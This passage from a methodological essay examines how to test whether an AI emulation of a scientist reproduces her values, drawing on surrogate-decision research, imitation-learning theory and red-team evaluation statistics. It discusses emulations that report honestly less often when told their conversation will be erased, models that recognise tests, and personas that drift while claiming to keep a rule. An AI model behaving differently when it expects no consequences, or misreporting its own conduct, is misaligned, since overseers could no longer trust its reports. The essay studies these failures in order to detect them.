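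Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on polls of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where they could compare it with surrogates, such as a husband or daughter, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

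Later findings are mixed, but they don't show relatives to be much more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median agreement of 71% across studies, with a range from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were noticeably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, discussion may make surrogates more confident without improving their knowledge of the patient's wishes.

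High agreement can also be little better than chance. In a study of stroke treatment, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates matched patients on 96% of answers about whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates said yes equally often, so they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

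*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that relatives misjudge a patient's wishes partly because they mix in their own. The scientist's colleagues would probably do the same. A colleague who would never mislead a funder may find it hard to believe that the scientist once did. Colleagues' predictions are still a useful benchmark, since an emulation that predicts her choices better than they do has some practical value. But their predictions are too inaccurate to serve as ground truth. If her colleagues and her emulation both predict that she would report the experiment, the agreement may come from a shared, idealised picture of her.

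### Language models as surrogates

These results led the ethicists Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, to suggest fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own writing and records to predict what she would want if she lost the ability to decide. They hoped it would respect her as an individual, which a rule based on polls does not.

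Nobody has yet tested the full proposal. The closest study is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It compared a model given only demographic facts, one given facts likely to appear in medical records, and one given more information about personal preferences. None of them was a language model trained on a patient's writing. The best accuracy was 70.6%. All three models did better than the participants' partners, even the one given only demographic facts, so doing better than a partner is a low standard for an emulation.

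Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposed personalised predictor (P4) can't work as promised. If a patient's records contain statements about the treatment in question, her family can read them directly, along with details that fine-tuning discards, such as whether she was joking and how long ago she wrote. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model can still reproduce her style but has to take the substance from data about people in general, and a grieving family might not notice the difference. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that shows the family the patient's own words, with dates and sources, and leaves the decision to them.

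Her dilemma seems too stark, because a patient's records can be partly relevant. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but may have written for years about her father's last illness, her dread of dependence and her impatience with doctors. A model might combine many weak clues like these, which no single quotation would convey. A tester can check whether it does by substituting another patient's records, as in the control with another scientist's archive.

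In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues accept that no method of predicting a patient's preferences can be fully validated. An unconscious patient can't confirm the prediction, and she may die if doctors withhold treatment. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her later opinion may differ from the one she would have given before. As the best available substitute, they propose comparing every method on people who can still answer and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they regain it. The weakness of this substitute is that it relies on hypothetical answers. A healthy person who says she would refuse a ventilator is predicting her own wishes in a condition she has never been in.

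### Fidelity and goodness

Past conduct and considered judgement are hardest to reconcile when the conduct looks like a lapse. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, while the unsympathetic one mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. On the usual view, these differences should not affect the legal question of whether he had aided war crimes.

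The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one, and they did not reliably follow the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40% of the time.

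Posner and Saran also tested four newer models on the complete documents, at two settings each. The models favoured the sympathetic defendant in three of these eight tests, favoured the unsympathetic defendant in one, and showed no effect in four. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. That seems doubtful, since the details about the defendant's character were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

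The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that training a model on published opinions would teach it to be swayed as judges are. The scientist's archive could have the same limitation. If flattery from a funder leads her to soften her reports, she will give other reasons in her letters, and an emulation may learn those reasons without learning to be swayed by flattery.

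Whether an emulation should learn the susceptibility depends on what the emulation is for. A lawyer preparing an appeal wants to know how a particular judge will vote, so the emulation should reproduce the judge's lapses. A court that let an emulation draft rulings would want it to correct those lapses. An emulation that resists flattery better than the scientist does predicts her conduct poorly, but may be what she wants as a secretary.

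It is also unclear who should decide what counts as a lapse. Some legal scholars think judges should only apply the rules, while others think good judges depart from the rules when following them leads to bad results. Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard can establish whether the model or the judges decided better. They lean towards the judges because law students in a parallel experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. This argument assumes that experience improves judgement on this point, which the experiment did not test.

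The tester can report separate scores for agreement with what the scientist does and agreement with what she endorses. Where what she does conflicts with what she endorses, she should decide which the emulation follows. A builder who decides for her that sympathy, ambition or fondness for students is a defect, and trains it out, has replaced her values with the builder's own. The same replacement may already have happened through the underlying model without anyone deciding on it, and a tester who scored only for good behaviour would count it as a success.

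Each judge decided only one version of the case, so nobody knows which judges were swayed by sympathy. An emulation of one particular judge would therefore have no known answer to match.

### Situations without precedent

An emulation will face situations that the scientist never could. Someone can run a thousand copies of it at once, restore it to an earlier state or delete it after one conversation, whereas the scientist has had to live with the consequences of every letter she wrote.

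A person's past conduct can't settle how she would behave in situations she never faced. Suppose she never misleads a funder. She may be unwilling to mislead anyone, or unwilling only when she would have to live with the result. Both dispositions would have led to the same letters throughout her career, much as an agent's path through a single maze can fit several accounts of its goals. They would lead to different behavior only when the emulation can expect to be reset, and so won't have to live with the result. Her records contain no such case, so more letters would not help.

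Brunet conjectures that if an agent knows its operators can undo what happens to it, and this knowledge affects its behaviour, it will not keep up the caution and commitment of someone whose acts are final. He expects people close to the original to notice eventually. The conjecture has several conditions, including that the agent can't easily fake the signs of having something at stake. He also points out that a saved copy can't change the agent's behaviour if the agent doesn't know about it. The effect depends on what the agent believes about its situation, and he proposes an experiment that varies this belief separately from what the operators can actually do.

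For the funder's letter, the tester could tell the emulation in half the runs that it will permanently remember the exchange, and in the other half that its operators will erase the conversation. If the emulation reports the failed experiment less often when it expects erasure, the tester still needs to know whether the scientist would have changed in the same way. Her own forecast is less reliable than usual here because nobody has experienced being erased, and her colleagues know no more than she does.

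Another difficulty is that copying can multiply a small fault. If the scientist shades the truth in one letter out of 20, a thousand faithful copies that each write one letter will shade it in about 50. If a phrase in a widely used form letter triggers the fault, the copies may all shade the truth on the same day. Each copy would be as honest as she is, but together they would do something she has never done and might find appalling.

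That leaves what she endorses on reflection, but she may have no settled view. It would be more honest to treat these cases as her decisions than as facts about her to predict. She can write down what the copies may promise in her name, how many may run and which letters they must pass to her. Using what Brunet calls a "delegate", a partial clone with a limited task and lifespan, would prevent many of the unprecedented situations. When one does arise, the tester can at least check whether the emulation asks her, as she has been known to ask others about a difficult letter.

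### A source whose values are known

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by replacing the source person with a language model. They would train the source model to have particular values, build an emulation from its writing, and test which of those values the emulation shares.

The tester might fine-tune two copies of a model to write in the same dry style, but train one to hold back results that nobody has repeated and the other to send them at once. Each copy would then write several thousand ordinary letters, and the tester would control how many touch on when to share results. The tester would build an emulation from each set of letters, using a model from a different family to reduce the risk of the hidden transmission that Gisler and colleagues found between copies of the same model. Each emulation and its source would then face the same new situations. The cross-imitation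 experiment used part of this design and found that training passed on a model's writing but hardly changed claimed identity. It did not measure choices.

Using a source model makes the right answer much more certain. The tester can run the model a thousand times on the same letter, which puts its rate of holding a result back within about three percentage points, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. What the model says in an interview matches what the tester can observe it doing. The tester can also put it in situations that no person has faced. For example, if the tester tells both models that their operators will erase the conversation, the source's response is the right answer for the emulation.

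Such a source would also let researchers measure how well a short test works. Suppose they build 40 emulations and, after thousands of situations each, find that 20 reproduce the source's rule and 20 do not. If 18 of the first group and 4 of the second pass a short test with five letters, a pass is 4.5 times as likely from an emulation that has the rule. Researchers can't calculate that figure for emulations of people, because they can't put a person through thousands of situations to find out what her rule is.

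When a source model is said to have "known values", the tester knows only what the training was meant to instil. The model may have learned something narrower, such as a habit of holding results back whenever a letter contains the word "funder". The standard has to be what the source model does across many situations, including those where acting on the values means giving something up, rather than what its trainers intended.

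The drawback of using a source model is that it differs from a person in ways that may make the test easier. A value instilled by a few hours of fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in text than one that a person acquired, along with its exceptions, over decades. The source model's letters will also be more uniform than a person's and closer to what another language model writes by default, which may make them easier to learn from. Unlike many people, a source model also has no career, student or reputation to protect when it writes.

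Researchers can give source models some of the inconsistency found in people. They could train one to be honest with funders but not about expenses, so that its honesty in one setting predicts its honesty in the other as poorly as it did among Hartshorne and May's children. They could train another to let sympathy influence its decisions but give only legal reasons for them, as the judges did. If an emulation built from that model's opinions gave the same reasons but ignored sympathy, this would support Posner and Saran's suspicion about training on published opinions.

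When the source is a language model, failures would be more informative than successes. If a method can't recover one simple rule from thousands of consistent letters written by a model, it is unlikely to recover the scientist's rule from an archive in which she mentions it twice and breaks it once. Success would show only that the method can copy a value from a language model.

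## How much a set of passed tests supports

Suppose the scientist's emulation has met the tester's chosen standard in 300 out of 300 tests. In each test, a funder asked it to leave out a failed experiment, and it kept the experiment in the report. This record limits how often the emulation can be failing, but it doesn't show why the emulation succeeds, since the underlying model might have done the same without the scientist's archive.

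### From no failures to a failure rate

If the emulation fails on a share p of such letters, and the letters are independent, it will pass n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 letters the bound is 0.99%. A common shortcut is 3/n, which works well when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no complications so far.

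A failure rate of 1% still means about 100 failures in 10,000 decisions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which covers safety tests of AI models, Kaur (2026) calculates that lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. Kaur also calculates that 520 clean trials should shift a tester's odds by a factor of about 14 towards a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. The second shift is small because neither rate would be likely to produce a failure in so few trials. A clean record is therefore good evidence only against common failures.

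If the scientist herself keeps a commitment only nine times in ten, a perfect record also makes the emulation stricter than she is.

### Repeated runs of the same letter

A tester can easily run one letter many times, but the extra runs add less than their number suggests. The within-situation correlation, ρ, is 0 if the runs of a letter are independent and 1 if they always come out the same way. With m runs of each letter and n runs in total, a standard approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

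n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Thirty letters run ten times each make 300 runs. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, those runs give as much information as 300/5.5, or about 55, independent trials, and the shortcut puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 5.5%, or 550 failures in 10,000 decisions. Running each letter a thousand times would hardly help, because at this correlation 30 letters can never give as much information as more than 60 independent trials.

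The correlation can be much higher than 0.5. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 225 short dilemmas about cultural values and ran each dilemma 30 or 50 times at the least random setting. The median correlation was 0.985, so each model's usable answers, at least 6,338 of them, were worth only 214 to 296 independent ones. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the survey answers of 340 real people, ten times each. A similar measure of consistency ranged from 0.60 to 0.98, depending on the model and the question.

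The tester has to estimate ρ from letters on which the emulation sometimes fails, because runs that all pass look the same whether or not they are independent. Kaur also warns that putting n_eff into the formula for independent trials is only a rough method. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from letter to letter, gives a bound of about 3.4% for the same 30 letters and the same correlation. Counting each letter only once is the cautious choice and gives a bound of 9.5%.

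New letters are therefore a better use of a fixed budget than more runs of the same letters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example with 400 texts, a success rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.1 within each group of texts. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if the texts come in groups of ten and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50. The new letters have to differ in substance, since rewordings of one plot add little.

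A report of the results should state what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic tested five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive single responses, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

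### Sampling and searching

To estimate a failure rate, a tester defines a population of letters and draws from it at random. A tester looking for weaknesses instead keeps changing the letter until the emulation fails. Suppose such a tester gets the emulation to drop the failed experiment in 12 of 40 attempts, mostly by mentioning a promise the scientist never made. The builder then knows what to repair, but the 30% depends on the tester's skill and persistence, so it isn't an estimate of how often the emulation would fail with ordinary funders.

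Kaur also points out that an expert who searches for a failure by sending a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run only one trial. How strongly a failed search supports the commitment depends on how well the search distinguishes emulations that have it from those that lack it. Suppose the search breaks 90% of emulations that lack the commitment and 10% of those that have it. If it fails to break the scientist's emulation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1 in favour of the commitment. If it would break 85% of emulations that have the commitment, the ratio is only 0.15/0.1, or 1.5 to 1. The tester can estimate how often the search breaks emulations that lack the commitment by trying it on some that are known to lack it, such as one built from the archive of the colleague who sends results at once.

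The two kinds of test need separate letters. Before anyone builds the emulation, the tester can divide the letters at random into a working set and a sealed set, keeping all versions of a plot in the same set. The searcher and the builder use only the working set. The tester opens the sealed set once, to test the final version. If the builder then repairs the emulation using failures from the sealed set, those letters become training material, and the next estimate needs new ones.

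Reusing the sealed letters can mislead even if nobody trains on them. An emulation with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 independent letters. If the builder tests ten versions with that failure rate, each on its own 300 letters, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reporting only the passing version's score would make that version look better than it is.

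The pass rule and the rules for excluding a run also have to be written down before the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, fixed its tolerance for wrongly admitted components at 20% in advance. In a control test, the evaluator admitted none of 20, and the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% for cases of that kind instead of a rate of zero.

Demanding a perfect record can be too strict. An emulation with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail at least one of 300 letters 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 letters gives the same 1% bound, and the same emulation would pass that test 92% of the time. A tester who wants the bounds on four commitments to all hold at once can divide the 5% error allowance among them, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests for systems with several pass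 conditions. Each commitment then needs about 437 trials without a failure for a 1% bound, instead of 299.

### Letters unlike the ones tested

These bounds apply only to the population from which the tester drew the letters. Suppose 2% of the scientist's difficult letters come from distressed students, and the tests included none of these. The emulation could fail on all of those letters. Even if it fails on at most 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate could be about 3%. If distressed students wrote half the letters, the overall rate could be above 50%. Testing the emulation on more letters from funders would not lower either figure.

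Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the queries. This shows how narrow a test set can be, but not that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

The most relevant population is the scientist's own mail, but messages that put pressure on her may be so rare that testers would have to read about 30,000 messages to find 300 cases. Most testers will have to write letters instead, and their bound will then apply only to the kinds of letters they thought to write. They can at least list the kinds of sender, request and pressure in her mail, write letters for each, and report any kinds they left out.

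### Small errors in a long task

In a real correspondence, the emulation's reply to one letter affects the next letter it receives, and a test made of single letters doesn't capture this. Suppose the emulation tells a funder that the failed experiment is "still in progress", and a month later the funder asks for the data. The scientist never wrote such an evasion, so her archive gives the emulation no example of how she would get out of one.

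In imitation learning, machines learn a task from an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that an imitator's extra errors can grow with the square of the task's length, because its actions influence its later inputs. The result is relevant to language models because, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes, learning to predict the next word is a special case of imitation learning.

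Let ε be the chance of a wrong decision in situations the expert's examples cover, and T the number of decisions in the task. The imitator makes its first mistake at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it is lost from then on, it gets all T − t + 1 remaining decisions wrong, counting the first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain the quadratic growth. When εT is small, the expected number of wrong decisions is about εT²/2. With ε at 1%, which 300 clean letters can barely exclude, the totals are:

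| Decisions in the task | Wrong decisions if mistakes don't spread | Wrong decisions if the imitator never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Doubling the task from 20 decisions to 40 doubles the errors in the middle column and nearly quadruples those on the right.

The right-hand column is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the general theorem as

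J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the total cost of a task, each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the imitator and π* is the expert. Some tasks do produce quadratic growth. But if the expert could get back on track within a few steps of a mistake, and the imitator's error rate is ε even in the situations it brings about itself, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. To achieve this, Ross and colleagues let the imitator act, ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, and add her answers to the training data. The scientist could do the same by answering the funder's request for data as if she had inherited the evasion.

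*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later narrowed the conditions for quadratic growth. It analysed imitators that learn with the usual loss function for language models and use the same parameters at every step. If one of the models the imitator could learn behaves exactly like the expert, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's grows at most linearly with the number of steps. If the expert's choices vary, as people's do, the gap can still grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable.

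Any available model will also probably behave somewhat differently from the scientist. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when that happens, standard training can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence, even with unlimited data. One cause is that a rare context can dominate the training loss, so the model fits it at the expense of common ones. For a simple class of models, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to the square root of the length. These theorems describe simplified learners, so they are a reason to test an emulation on long tasks, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real one will fail.

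### What long tasks add

An emulation can change over a long conversation even if it makes no mistake that spreads. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. With no reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and instructions about the behaviours that had faded or become exaggerated slowed it by 87%. The paper also cites evidence that a model may answer direct questions in character while its spontaneous behaviour drifts. If asked halfway through a task, the scientist's emulation could therefore say that it still reports failures when it no longer does.

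When a persona drifts, it tends to move towards the underlying model's defaults. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, the models' personality scores moved away from their assigned characters' scores and towards the scores the same models got with no character, particularly when users gave them ordinary tasks.

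To measure the effect of length, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each dialogue at several points and asked the same test questions after each cut. A tester could similarly send the funder's letter after 0, 10 and 50 earlier messages. To measure recovery from mistakes, the tester could add a small evasion to an earlier reply in half the runs and leave that reply honest in the other half. If the emulation's next ten decisions are much worse after the evasion, its errors are compounding. Each correspondence counts as one trial, however many decisions it contains, because one early mistake may cause all the later ones.

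### A proposed protocol

The design below is a proposal for the scientist in the opening case. Its 20-point threshold and its cut-offs for "no conclusion" are judgements, not established standards.

1. The scientist chooses the rule to test, here her rule about unrepeated results, and the standard for a right answer. She answers 100 new letters that put the rule under pressure, then 30 of them again a month later. She also answers the matched controls for those 30.
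2. The builder makes five emulations with the same underlying model, method and instructions. They receive her archive, the archive of a colleague who sends such results at once, the colleague's choices rewritten in her style, the description "a careful scientist", and no personal information. None of them receives the test letters.
3. A searcher looks for weaknesses using a separate working set. The builder applies any repair to all five emulations and then makes no more changes.
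4. Each emulation answers the 100 letters and their controls five times, for 5,000 replies in all. Two judges score a neutral summary of each decision without knowing which emulation made it.
5. The tester records the exact text each emulation received, whether the pressure arrived, the decision, any refusal or evasion, and any sign that the model recognised a test. The tester averages the five runs of each letter before comparing emulations, and calculates the effect of pressure against the underlying model.

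Two emulations differ if the whole 95% interval for the gap between their rates of holding results back lies beyond 20 points. They are alike if the whole interval lies within 20 points either way. With 100 independent letters, the margin of error is usually no more than 14 points. The tester applies these rules to the letters with pressure:

| Result | Supports |
|---|---|
| Her emulation holds results back more often than each of the other four, and its agreement with her is no more than 10 points below her agreement with herself | Inheritance |
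| All five emulations are alike | Default values |
| Her emulation is like the one with only the description, or like the one with the colleague's choices in her style, and both hold results back more often than the one with no personal information | Stereotype |
| Any other pattern, fewer than 80 letters in which the pressure arrived, or fewer than 24 of her 30 repeated answers the same | No conclusion |

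If her emulation stands out in the controls but not under pressure, it has learned her rule but perhaps not how firmly she holds it. Her own answers to the controls and the pressured letters show whether she gives way too.

If the result supports inheritance, the tester opens a sealed set of 473 different letters and runs each once. The scientist reviews every departure from the rule, without knowing who wrote the reply, and counts as failures those she would never have made. If she counts no more than one failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for letters of that kind is at most 1%. The tester then runs 20 long correspondences, half with a planted evasion. If all 20 end well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for such correspondences is still 14%.
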